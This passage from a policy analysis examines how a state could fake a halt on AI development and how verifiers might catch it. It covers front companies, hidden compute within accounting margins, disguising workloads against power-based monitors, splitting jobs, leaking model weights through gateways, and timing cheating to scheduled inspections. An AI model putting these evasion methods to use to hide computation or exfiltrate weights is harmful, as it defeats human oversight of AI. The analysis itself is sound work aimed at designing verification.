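States have hidden much larger programs than this behind civilian organizations. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising to give up such weapons, and set up Biopreparat within about two years. Biopreparat was officially a civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology organization, and it did produce medicines and vaccines, but it also developed biological weapons. At its height it had around 40 sites and, according to its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, more than 30,000 employees.

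The weapons work stayed hidden for about 15 years. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. The decisive evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. When American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, their hosts still denied that there was a weapons program. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

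Biopreparat shows that a large secret does not always leak quickly. We assumed that each of the 5,000 officials with a hidden model on their laptops had a 0.1% chance per year of exposing it. At that rate, Biopreparat's staff of 30,000 would have exposed it about 30 times a year. But most of them could not leave the country, and many knew only their own part of the work.

The treaty also had no inspection system, so the Soviet Union didn't have to deceive regular inspectors. A halt with strong verification would be harder to fake. But the denials of 1991, and the need for an insider to explain what the buildings were for, suggest that access to buildings isn't enough when the equipment inside has a plausible civilian use.

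### How financial investigators look for fronts

An investigator usually starts by looking for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. This person may not be the owner listed on the official register, and many registers don't record beneficial owners at all. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a recent requirement to report their beneficial owners to the federal government.

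Website registrations and suppliers' filings can point to an owner who doesn't appear in the company register. On paper, one person owned all of Fortune Global, the Hong Kong company that was meant to receive Hao Global's second order. The Wire China found that someone had registered Fortune Global's website with an email address from Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, and that one of Fortune Global's suppliers had described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. Neither clue would prove control in court, but together they give an investigator good reason to ask for bank records.

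Payments can be more revealing. On 15 January 2025, Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global, and two days later Hsu paid the same amount to Lenovo as a deposit. An ordinary business buys with its own money or a loan, adds a margin and holds stock. A company that receives money and promptly passes on the same amount may be buying for someone else. Banks already look for this pattern to detect money laundering, though many honest brokers move money this way too.

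Procurement records allow a third check, which is whether a purchase makes sense for the buyer. A property company ordering A100s, for example, would look suspicious. Avellar and Grunewald rate comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business as low in effectiveness. That seems right, because a careful operator would choose a cloud company as its front, and a cloud company's purchases of AI chips would look normal. They give a medium rating to fuller customer checks, which search company records for hidden owners. They also warn that these customer checks can screen a buyer before delivery but can't monitor it afterwards.

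A front company can also exploit a rule's exemptions. A CBS News investigation, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained Nvidia chips and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. BIS's November 2026 rule exempts recipients with a US parent, so to enforce it BIS has to find out who controls that parent.

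### Applying money-laundering controls to AI computing

Anti-money-laundering laws make private companies do part of the investigating. Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions to a government agency, which can combine reports from many banks. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI, in which banks would flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, and governments would monitor payments to chip manufacturers and compare them with customs records. As a precedent, they cite a bank's report that led US authorities to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds.

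The same paper lists shell companies as a way of evading financial monitoring. If 62 front companies each buy 16 chips at $25,000 per chip, each company spends $400,000, and no single bank is likely to notice anything unusual. The system would therefore have to combine records about different companies. It might connect two small firms because they share a director and a repair contractor, or because their servers arrived in the same shipment. Building permits, requests for grid connections and job advertisements could add further links.

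Checking companies for several signs of a hidden owner would work considerably better than checking one transaction at a time. It would help most with dispersed sites, because they share an owner and some staff. Combining tests could also shorten the list of companies for inspectors to investigate. Suppose 30,000 companies buy AI servers in a year and a test for pass-through payments wrongly flags 5% of them, or 1,500 companies. If a second test, for shared directors or addresses, is independent and has the same error rate, both tests will wrongly flag only 75 companies, which is a manageable number to investigate. These numbers are illustrative, and real tests would rarely be fully independent.

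The system would also collect a lot of sensitive information about honest businesses. Cloud providers won't want a rival government to learn who their customers are or how fast they are expanding. As a compromise, each country's own agency could keep the raw records and share only the cases that fail several tests. The verifier would then have to trust that agency, which is difficult when the operator is the agency's own government.

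Money-laundering controls generally work poorly against states. A government can pay a domestic chip maker through its own banks, or out of a secret budget, and no foreign bank will see the payment. The United States has an advantage with international purchases because many dollar payments pass through American banks. The payments from Company-1, for example, went through financial institutions in New York. China has no comparable way to track American purchases, so it would need the agreement to guarantee access to records.

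### Cheap to create, risky to use

Forming a company takes little time or money. Using it creates relationships with a bank, a landlord, a chip supplier, a freight company and usually an accountant, and each of them receives documents the operator can't take back. If 20 outsiders each have a 2% chance of exposing the front in a given year, independently of one another, the chance that at least one does so is 33%. For a front that deals with only five outsiders, it is about 10%. (Both figures are illustrative.)

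A single front that buys a lot attracts attention. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, according to reporting that Epoch cites. Spreading purchases among many fronts makes each one less noticeable but involves more outsiders. If each of 625 fronts had a 5% chance of exposure in a year, about 31 would be exposed that year.

The penalties may not deter people who work for a front. In June 2026, a California court sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips illegally (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). But the threat of a longer sentence can persuade an intermediary to cooperate, as Sun has agreed to do. Brokers who work for a fee are probably less loyal to the operator than its own staff are.

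The operator's duty to declare its computing power should also cover computing power it pays for or uses under another company's name. Negotiators could require sellers of AI chips and computing power to identify each buyer's beneficial owner and tell the verifier in confidence. A seller that knowingly hid an owner would then share responsibility for the violation. Even with these rules, a verifier that has linked a data center to the operator still has to find out what the chips there are computing.

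## Passing AI work off as other computing

An operator can also leave its declared chips where they are and lie about what they are computing. This works only if the halt still allows those chips to run something, so a verified power-off rules it out. Under a partial halt that permits scientific work, search, advertising or older AI models, the operator can try to hide the halted model among the permitted jobs.

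The operator then needs no secret building, undeclared chips or front company. Its main cost is the income it gives up from permitted work. For 1,000 chips, that would be the $18 million to $26 million a year they could earn in rent, or nothing if they would have stood idle. (These figures are illustrative, as are the others for our operator below.) But the verifier knows where all the chips are and may be able to put instruments next to them.

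### Compute accounting

The verifier can start by checking whether the operator's reports add up. It measures how much time the chips had, subtracts the time they were idle and the time the reported work needed, and asks the operator to explain what is left. For our operator, a 30-day month might look like this:

| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| 100,000 chips for 720 hours | 72.0 million |
| Idle time shown by power meters | −7.2 million |
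| Time needed for the reported work | −61.7 million |
| Unexplained | 3.1 million |

Here the operator has reported 8.8 × 10²⁵ operations of permitted work. Programs achieve only part of a chip's top speed, a share called utilization. At 40% utilization, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the reported work needs 61.7 million chip-hours.

The unexplained 3.1 million chip-hours equal about 4,300 chips running all month. They may have an innocent explanation, such as crashed jobs that nobody recorded. Hidden work that doesn't show up in the accounts is a worse problem. If the operator's software achieved 44% utilization, the reported work took only 56.1 million chip-hours. The operator could have used the other 5.6 million, equal to another 7,800 chips running all month, on the halted model without changing the table.

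If the reported work really ran and the rest of the accounts balance, this gives an upper bound:

hidden work ≤ capacity × (measurement error + overstated inefficiency)

Both terms in the brackets are shares of total capacity. Measurement error covers faulty meters and time wrongly recorded as idle. Overstated inefficiency is the extra chip time that the operator claims its permitted work needed. With a combined margin of 5%, our operator could conceal 5,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 312 copies of its model and handle about 31,200 conversations at once, five times as many as the 1% remnant could. To rule out anything larger than that remnant, the verifier would need a combined margin of 1%.

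### What limits the margin

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting with sensors outside the chips. The verifier can count active chip-hours and assume that the operator's software is efficient, as in the table. It can estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use and compare the estimate with the reported number. Or it can check whether each chip's power use over time fits the reported job.

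With the first method, the verifier has to judge how efficient the software should be. Baker and colleagues note that utilization ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. An estimate that is too low leaves room for hidden work, while one that is too high leaves an honest operator with less efficient software unable to account for all its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an operator improve its software, perhaps with compensation for the knowledge the verifier shares. This would be unusual for a rival state, but it may be easier than arguing about every discrepancy.

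Power measurements avoid some of this guesswork, but they have a large uncertainty of their own. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing a power meter would fail to exclude. They start from a simple relationship:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The energy per operation depends on the chip's voltage, the number of bits in each value, where the data is stored and even the values being multiplied. The same meter reading could therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

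Two limits apply to the hidden work. It has to fit within the uncertainty about how much energy the reported work used, and it has to fit into the time that the reported work left free. Kimpson and colleagues express the hidden work, β, as a share of what the chips could do in the format the operator reported:

β = the smaller of h × (r₁ − r₀) ÷ r₂ + s and γ × (1 − h)

In this formula, h is the share of capacity that the reported work uses, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energies per reported operation, and r₂ is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The term s allows for uncertainty about overhead such as idle power, and γ is how much faster the hidden work can run because it uses a different number format.

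They then measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips. If the results applied to our operator's chips, they would mean the following:

| What the verifier has | β | Hidden capacity in the running example (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings alone, worst case | 1.16 | More than the full 100,000 |
| Power readings alone, against a schedule designed to match the expected energy | At least 0.41 | At least 41,000 |
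| Power readings and the tightest extra restrictions | 0.059 | 5,900 |

The worst case can exceed 100% because an A100 handles some number formats twice as fast as others. It also assumes that every uncertain quantity takes the value most favorable to the operator at once, which may be impossible on a real machine. The 41% figure is more worrying because it comes from a specific schedule. To get down to 5.9%, the verifier needs much more than a meter, including the ability to re-run the reported work under the same operating conditions. Even then, this is slightly worse than the 5% we assumed. Kimpson and colleagues also assume a perfect meter and truthful reports of the declared work, so a real verifier would probably do worse.

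By the second half of the formula, if verified work fills 95% of capacity, the remaining time is worth at most 10% of capacity, even if hidden work runs at double speed and however much the power meter misses. An agreement could therefore require the operator to switch off chips it doesn't need for permitted work. Our operator might keep 30,000 chips running for its older models and turn off the other 70,000 under seal. A 5% margin would then conceal 1,500 chips instead of 5,000.

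More sensors also help. A few ordinary electricity meters can measure a whole data center, but their readings include the cooling equipment and network switches, whose power use the verifier must estimate and subtract. Baker and colleagues think that small margins may require a sensor for every chip. That would mean making and installing millions worldwide, and fitting them between the chip and its power supply might require changes to the servers. Baker and colleagues expect even the best methods of observing chips from outside to leave significant error bars.

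### Telling workloads apart

A verifier that can't count operations precisely might still recognize what kind of program is running. Researchers have tried this in several experiments, mostly to distinguish training from inference.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings per second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it.

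The researchers then tested four ways of disguising training as inference, checking whether the software could detect each one after learning from the other three. It detected three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth, which trains only a small part of the model and spends most of its time on ordinary inference, was detected 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to check for a telltale dip in power raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced the operator's training speed by 28% to 69%.

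In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) describes software that learns only the current patterns of permitted work and raises an alarm when the current departs from them, so the verifier doesn't need to guess how an operator might cheat. He counted idling and inference as permitted and training as forbidden. In 23.4 hours of recordings, the software flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows that contained training, even under five disguises. When training alternated with permitted inference, it caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

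A third study uses readings from the chip's own sensors, such as temperature, clock speed and power use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected data from 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference and 19 non-AI workloads.

| Study | Measurement | Result without disguises | Result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
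| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one chip, 5 seconds | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current probe, continuous | One alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | At least 99.9% of windows |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own sensors, 15 to 60 seconds | Reliable detection of training | 98.2% on average, 42.6% for the hardest disguise |

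Gargiulo and Kulp point out that software under the operator's control reads the chip's own sensors, so the operator could invent the readings or replay old ones. An external probe avoids that problem, but the verifier needs access to the building and a way to stop the operator from tampering with the probe.

These results are impressive for a ban on training, but they are much less useful for detecting a false halt, where the forbidden activity is inference. All the disguises in the two current-probe studies hide training, and Kimpson's method treats inference as benign. Gargiulo and Kulp show that software can usually tell undisguised inference from undisguised non-AI work. But they didn't test an operator that tries to make inference look like a weather simulation, so their 97% doesn't show how well detection would work in that case.

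If the halt permits older models, the verifier's job is even harder. The halted model and a permitted one both do inference, often with a similar design, and the software would have to tell which is running. This may be possible. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that recovered a model's architecture from physical signals, so those signals carry information about the model. Kimpson's approach could also be adapted by training the software to recognize the permitted models and treat everything else as suspicious. Someone would need to test this against an operator that makes the halted model imitate a permitted one.

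False alarms are another difficulty at this scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day, too many for the verifier to send an inspector to each. One alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, though. The verifier could also ignore alarms that don't recur and, since each copy of our operator's model needs 16 chips, look for alarms on neighboring chips at the same time.

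A cheaper option is to put one meter on the entire site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) searches a site's total power use for the regular rhythm of training steps. It uses simulated power data and also treats inference as the innocent alternative. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, a method that uses detailed measurements inside the chip to identify inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. Those measurements add an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300%, so they might suit spot checks but not continuous monitoring.

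Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that classifying computing work by power use and similar measurements will be difficult when the operator is a state. They think it might work if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code and could use it to record correctly labeled examples. Kimpson found that incomplete or corrupt recordings of permitted work can undermine his method. An operator that mixes activity from the supposedly halted model into those first recordings would train the monitor to accept it.

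### Adding up work split into small jobs

An operator can also divide its work into jobs that each look too small to matter. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting requirement. They propose that cloud providers identify their customers, record basic figures for every large job and share those figures with each other or a regulator.

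Their method first flags any job that could be part of a training run because of its total operations, its speed or the amount of data its machines exchange. They set the operations limit low, at around 10²⁴ when the law requires reporting at 10²⁶. The method then adds up each customer's flagged jobs, combining those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within a few years, someone investigates.

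Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can add activity to a job but can't remove any of the computing, speed or data exchange that training requires. For instance, an operator might add fake internet traffic to make training look like running a chatbot, but the training operations could still be counted. This is a good argument for counting resources rather than recognizing patterns. It has a slight weakness, since an operator can train more slowly. Seferis and Fist answer that a model that takes three years or more to train would be out of date before it was finished.

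The paper relies on reasoning rather than experiments and assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. Its stated failure case is training that needs almost no communication between sites. Ordinary inference never needs more than that, and it doesn't have to reach a total amount of computation. One copy of our operator's model, writing a 1,000-word answer every minute in each of 100 conversations, would take about seven years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

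To check a halt, the verifier should instead total each customer's chip time, as it should for computing rented abroad, and then ask what the customer used it for. A customer that rents 16 chips for each of 300 supposedly separate projects would stand out as a user of 4,800 chips. This method depends on knowing who the customer is, and the operator may have disguised that.

### Scientific and other non-AI work

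The verifier can check AI work partly because so much of it has the same structure, whereas other computing is more varied. A climate model, a simulation of airflow over a wing and a search for new drugs all use different software, and an outsider may have little idea how long each should take. If our operator reported that 5,000 chips were simulating nuclear weapons, it would also have a good reason to keep inspectors from seeing the code.

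Baker and colleagues offer several ways to handle such work. The operator could move it to ordinary processors, or do the task with a neural network so that the verifier can treat it as AI work. The two sides could develop a special test for a particular program, or examine the code and how it moves data. If the work isn't sensitive, the operator could show the verifier what it is doing. Some results are also easy to check. Anyone can confirm within moments that a computer has mined cryptocurrency, for example.

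Moving the work to ordinary processors allows a simple rule that AI chips may not share a building with other computing, apart from the equipment they need to operate. Suppose our operator's building contains 100 MW of AI chips and 50 MW of ordinary servers. If the verifier's estimate for the ordinary servers is off by 5%, the error is 2.5 MW, enough to run 2,500 H100s. Putting the servers in a separate building removes that error. Any AI chip that inspectors find in a building meant for ordinary computing is also a violation, whatever it was running.

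This rule requires no new technology, so it could take effect long before most of the alternatives. But moving equipment takes months and costs money, and many scientific programs run far more slowly without AI chips. Negotiators might allow a few exceptions, such as a national weather center with a fixed number of chips and code that the verifier has examined. The total number of exempt chips should be small, because the verifier has to assume that all of them could be running the halted model.

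Common-sense questions can also help a verifier check what computing was used for. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations. The verifier could ask who uses the forecasts, how much storage they take up and which meteorologists work on them. A real program has users, staff and years of old results. An operator could invent some of these, but each invention would require more people to keep the secret.

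Search and advertising fall in between. They are existing businesses with legitimate customers, but they use neural networks, so software that separates AI from non-AI work wouldn't tell them apart from the halted model. The verifier would have to check the particular models they run.

### Re-running samples of reported work

If the operator says that a permitted model produced certain answers, the verifier can pick some at random and run the same model on the same questions. A wrong answer would show that the report was false. If a share p of the reports are false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

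1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the reports are false, 60 checks give a 95% chance of catching the operator. If 1% are false, about 300 checks give the same chance. The number of checks needed is the same whether the operator has produced a million answers or a billion, so the verifier can check a large service with little work.

Re-running catches invented work, but it doesn't reveal work the operator never reported or show how long the original run took. An operator that did all the work it reported, but claimed to have used twice as many chip-hours as it did, would pass. The verifier therefore also needs compute accounting. Baker and colleagues suggest rejecting large numbers of duplicate jobs and checking the operator's code for calculations that serve no purpose. They expect the code check to be harder.

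The method also requires the second run to match the first, but AI models don't always give exactly the same answer twice. Tiny rounding differences can change a word, which then affects everything that follows. Baker and colleagues list six causes of such differences and conclude that fairly straightforward methods could eliminate all of them. Later, in April 2026, DeepSeek released software that makes inference exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

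The operator would have to keep its users' questions for later checks. Storage adds only about 0.01% to the cost of inference, according to Baker and colleagues, but some customers choose AI services whose providers promise to keep no data. Keeping the data for only a few days would reduce the risk of storing it.

Finding a place to run the checks may be harder. The operator won't give its model to a rival, and the rival won't trust results from the operator's computers. They would need a separate data center that both trust, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods in their survey need years of research and development, and they list trusted data centers among those that need an early start.

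### Recording all traffic in and out

A supposedly halted model running secretly inside a declared data center is of little use until its answers reach someone, so the verifier could monitor the building's network connections.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway through which all traffic to and from a data center must pass. The gateway computes a digital fingerprint of the data and sends only that to the verifier, while the operator stores the data. Later, the verifier asks for the original data behind some of the fingerprints. The operator submits it to a secure facility, which re-runs the work and checks that a permitted model produced it. If the operator can't supply data that matches a fingerprint, the verifier knows something is missing.

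Neither side has to trust the other's computers, because simple optical splitters copy the light in the cables. This lets the operator see that the verifier receives only fingerprints, and lets the verifier see that nobody has altered the fingerprints.

This approach suits a halt better than most others because it gives unreported inference the same weight as unreported training. But the gateway is still only a design. Its developers have run a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a connection at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, so a government could find out fairly soon whether it works.

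The main unsolved problem is again that AI models don't always repeat their answers exactly. As long as the verifier has to tolerate small differences, it can't prove that no other data is hidden in the permitted answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, 200,000 fully used chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a 1,000 GB model in less than three days. At that rate, our operator's 100,000 chips could leak about 20 megabits per second, while a hidden service on 5,000 chips would need about 25 to send its answers. Exact repeatability would prevent nearly all of this leakage, which makes DeepSeek's software relevant to arms control.

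The design also assumes that data can't bypass the gateway. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) argues that the verifier only has to keep leaks very slow. At 5 kilobits per second, moving a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years. Our operator's model would take about 50 years. MIRI estimates that the parts for the defenses would cost less than 1% of the price of the chips they protect, if the site also has guards, cameras and unannounced inspections. This is a preliminary estimate from a three-week research project, and nobody has built the complete system.

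The limit would be most valuable at the start of a partial halt. If inspectors watched the operator erase all storage at a site and load only permitted models, a slow leak would take too long to bring the halted model back. The operator would have to send the weights through the gateway, where they would leave fingerprints, or carry them past the guards. But Cankaya and colleagues don't yet limit how much information could be hidden in legitimate incoming data, so the gateway's record would be more useful as grounds for a later investigation than as a barrier.

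A slow leak is a bigger problem if the halted model is already inside the building. At 5 kilobits per second, a 6-kilobyte answer takes about ten seconds to send, so the link could carry about 9,000 answers a day. That is enough for an intelligence service with a few hundred difficult questions, though far too few for a service with 31,200 simultaneous conversations. The traffic record is also less useful if the model's users are other programs in the same building. An AI agent could spend weeks improving the operator's software there and send out only the finished code.

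### Volkswagen's emissions software

From the 2009 model year until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official laboratory emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as US rules allowed. Volkswagen installed it in about 11 million cars worldwide, including nearly 500,000 in the United States.

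The cars passed their official tests for years. In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, put portable emissions equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They didn't set out to expose anyone. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, exceeded the US emissions limit by roughly 5 to 35 times, depending on the car and the route. Both met the standard in a California government laboratory.

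The researchers published their results in May 2014, but Volkswagen blamed technical problems and carried out a recall that didn't solve them. It admitted to using the software only in September 2015, after US regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesel models.

A data center could similarly deceive inspectors who came on a fixed schedule by running only permitted work while they were there. Baker and colleagues recommend measuring at random times or so often that changing the workload before each measurement would be impractical. Continuous monitoring with the verifier's own sensors is better still, and it should cover the chips that serve real users.

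The West Virginia researchers could borrow a car and drive it, but a verifier cannot put a sensor in a data center without the owner's permission. The operator therefore has to agree to unannounced measurements before the halt begins, while it still has something to gain by agreeing.

Volkswagen also took 16 months to admit cheating after the first strong evidence appeared, which is longer than many halts would last. For evidence that is suspicious but inconclusive, Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps that starts with asking for clarification and investigating the site more closely. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI chips until the investigation ends. That would be expensive for an honest operator, so the agreement should specify in advance what evidence justifies it and who pays if the suspicion proves wrong.

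## How the traces add up when routes are combined

A careful operator would probably combine several routes, because each one leaves something exposed that another can hide. A secret building needs undeclared chips, which a front company can buy. A student model can answer the easy questions, so the building needs fewer chips. Rented capacity abroad can keep the service going until the building is ready. But each added route brings in more people, payments and records, and any of them may lead the verifier to the rest.

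### The basic calculation

Suppose several signals could each expose a false halt within a year, and that they are independent, so that missing one doesn't make the verifier more likely to miss another. If the signals have chances p₁, p₂ and so on of exposing the halt, then:

chance of staying hidden = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If five signals each have a 20% chance of exposing the operator in a year, the operator has about a 33% chance of staying hidden for one year and 11% for two. Very small chances also add up if there are enough of them. If each of the 625 small sites described earlier had a 0.1% chance of discovery in a year, the chance that all of them stayed hidden that year would be about 54%. Nobody has measured these probabilities or the ones for our operator below, so all of them are illustrations.

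Suppose our operator keeps its remaining 1,000 chips in one 1 MW building. A front company bought the chips and rents the building, 40 people run the service, and 200 officials use it.

| Source of exposure | Assumed chance in a year | Chance of staying hidden so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records that show 1,000 missing chips | 10% | 90% |
| Heat, power use or appearance of the building | 5% | 86% |
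| Five outsiders who deal with the front company, at 2% each | 10% | 77% |
| 40 staff, at 0.1% each | 4% | 74% |
| 200 users, at 0.1% each | 18% | 61% |

The chance of staying hidden falls to 37% after two years and 8% after five. On these assumptions, the verifier gains most by encouraging staff and users to talk. If rewards for whistleblowers doubled the chance that each staff member or user would talk, the operator's chance of staying hidden for a year would drop from 61% to 48%. Doubling the chance of spotting the building would lower it only to 58%.

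The same formula shows whether splitting up a site lowers the operator's risk of discovery. Suppose a single site with 10,000 chips has a 20% chance of being discovered in a year. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each are safer only if each has a chance below 2.2%. For 625 sites, the limit is 0.036%, or about one in 2,800. A 1 MW building might stay below 2.2%, since it looks like a supermarket from above. Staying below 0.036% is much harder when every site has a landlord and needs repairs.

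### When the signals fail together

Real signals are rarely independent. If the operator is a state, the same government may control the banks, the electricity utility, the customs office and the newspapers, and a decision to keep quiet would silence them all. Suppose five signals each have a 20% chance of exposing the operator within a year. In the extreme case, where all five depend on the same informant, the operator's chance of going undetected for the year is 80%, compared with 33% if the signals were independent.

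Signals can also fail together because some operators are more careful than others. Suppose each of five signals has a 5% chance per year of exposing a careful operator and a 35% chance of exposing a careless one, and that half of all operators are careful. The average chance is still 20%, but 44% of operators would stay hidden for one year. After two years, 31% would still be hidden, compared with the 11% that the simple formula gives. About 87% of those still hidden after the first year would be careful operators. A verifier who has found nothing for a year should therefore expect the second year's search to work less well than the first.

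Links between sites have the opposite effect. If each of 625 sites has a 0.1% chance of being found in a year, the verifier has a 46% chance of finding at least one. If that site doesn't lead to any others, the operator loses one copy of its model and keeps 624. If it leads to the system that distributes the questions, the operator may lose everything. If one discovery in ten does so, the operator has about a 6% chance of losing the whole network in a year. The formula gives the chance of a first discovery, but the value of that discovery depends on the investigation that follows, so it makes sense for a verifier to spend as much effort on following up a site as on finding one.

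### Too many leads

A verifier also has to tell true signals from false ones. Suppose the remnant could plausibly be in any of 10,000 buildings, and each of five tests has a 20% chance of flagging the right building and a 1% chance of flagging a wrong one.

If the verifier inspects every building that fails at least one test, it has a 67% chance of visiting the right one, but it must also visit about 490 wrong ones. At the US-Russian rate of 18 inspections a year, this would take 27 years. If the verifier visits only buildings that fail at least two tests, the number of wrong ones falls to about ten, but its chance of visiting the right one falls to 26%. The 33% figure for five signals therefore assumes that the verifier can inspect every building that fails a test.

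Some measurement errors remain no matter how often the verifier inspects. If the verifier's estimate of an operator's software efficiency is wrong by 5% in January, it will probably still be wrong by about 5% in December, so a year of accounts based on that estimate is little more useful than a month's. Combining the accounts with a different kind of evidence, such as the traffic leaving the building, helps more than repeating the same measurement.

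AI may make the problem worse. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and accessible and flood the information environment with disinformation and noise. An operator could deliberately add to the noise, for instance by planting false tips about innocent buildings. The article concludes that AI will therefore make human sources more important. That seems right for a halt, because an insider can say which of 490 buildings to visit. But the article also points out that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where an intelligence officer will operate, which would make insiders harder to meet safely.

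### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit, has tried to estimate how much computing power a state could hide in practice. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and verify each other's compliance. The plan pauses new training for about a year but lets inference on existing models continue, then allows monitored development to resume.

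The scenario's supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, and a competent American effort to trace them. The project estimates, with an 80% confidence interval, that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". Readers discussing *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* quoted the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

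In one of its replies, the project adds that the median is "before accounting for detection". This is hard to reconcile with the quoted sentence, which already seems to allow for some detection. Presumably the estimate accounts for what the United States might notice while China is diverting the chips, but not what it might find later.

The scenario traces existing chips mostly through paperwork. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's summary of the scenario, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, the two governments account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. These figures imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, so the median hidden project would have about 0.5% of the total.

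About 1% of chip sales have no traceable destination, mainly because smugglers kept no customer records and owners scrapped some chips. Satellites find the data centers that hold half of the untraced chips. For the other half, both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

Other accounts of the plan give similar figures. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox put the share of AI computing power in large data centers that owners could declare at about 99%. These figures all describe the same plan, so their agreement isn't independent support.

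Current evidence is less encouraging. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a million chips, or 5% of the world total, to remain unaccounted for. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China made up about 4% of the total at the end of 2025, and the chips in public allegations alone come to nearly 2%. Many of those chips may be in data centers that a verifier could easily find, so they don't all count as hidden. But a deal would need much better records than anyone has now to bring the hidden share down to 1%, and the AI Futures Project assumes that governments would be willing to give access to their companies' records.

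Hiding 1.5 million H100-equivalents would also take 150 sites if each held 10,000, the lower end of the range in which Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a concealed site. If each site had a 2% chance of being discovered in a year, the chance that all of them stayed hidden that year would be about 5%, so it matters a lot whether the median includes detection.

One branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario assumes a smaller covert project, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. The AI Futures Project thinks a project of that size would very likely be detected, but is less sure of this without new technology. By 2040 in the scenario, reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that can inspect a site without revealing its secrets have made governments confident that no covert project exists. Neither tool exists yet in a form that a rival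 government would trust, so negotiators shouldn't count on them for a halt in the next few years.

Some readers think the concern about cheating is overstated. In the online discussion, one argued that governments frightened enough to sign such a deal wouldn't want a covert project, and estimated an over 70% chance that espionage would uncover one with 100,000 chips. Another replied that each government could still gain power from having a better AI than the agreement allows, so fear would lower the agreed limit without removing the temptation to cheat. The second argument is stronger when both sides expect the halt to end, because whoever cheats will have a head start when it ends.

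The project's *Suggestions For Further Work* says that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and that further research could significantly improve the analysis.

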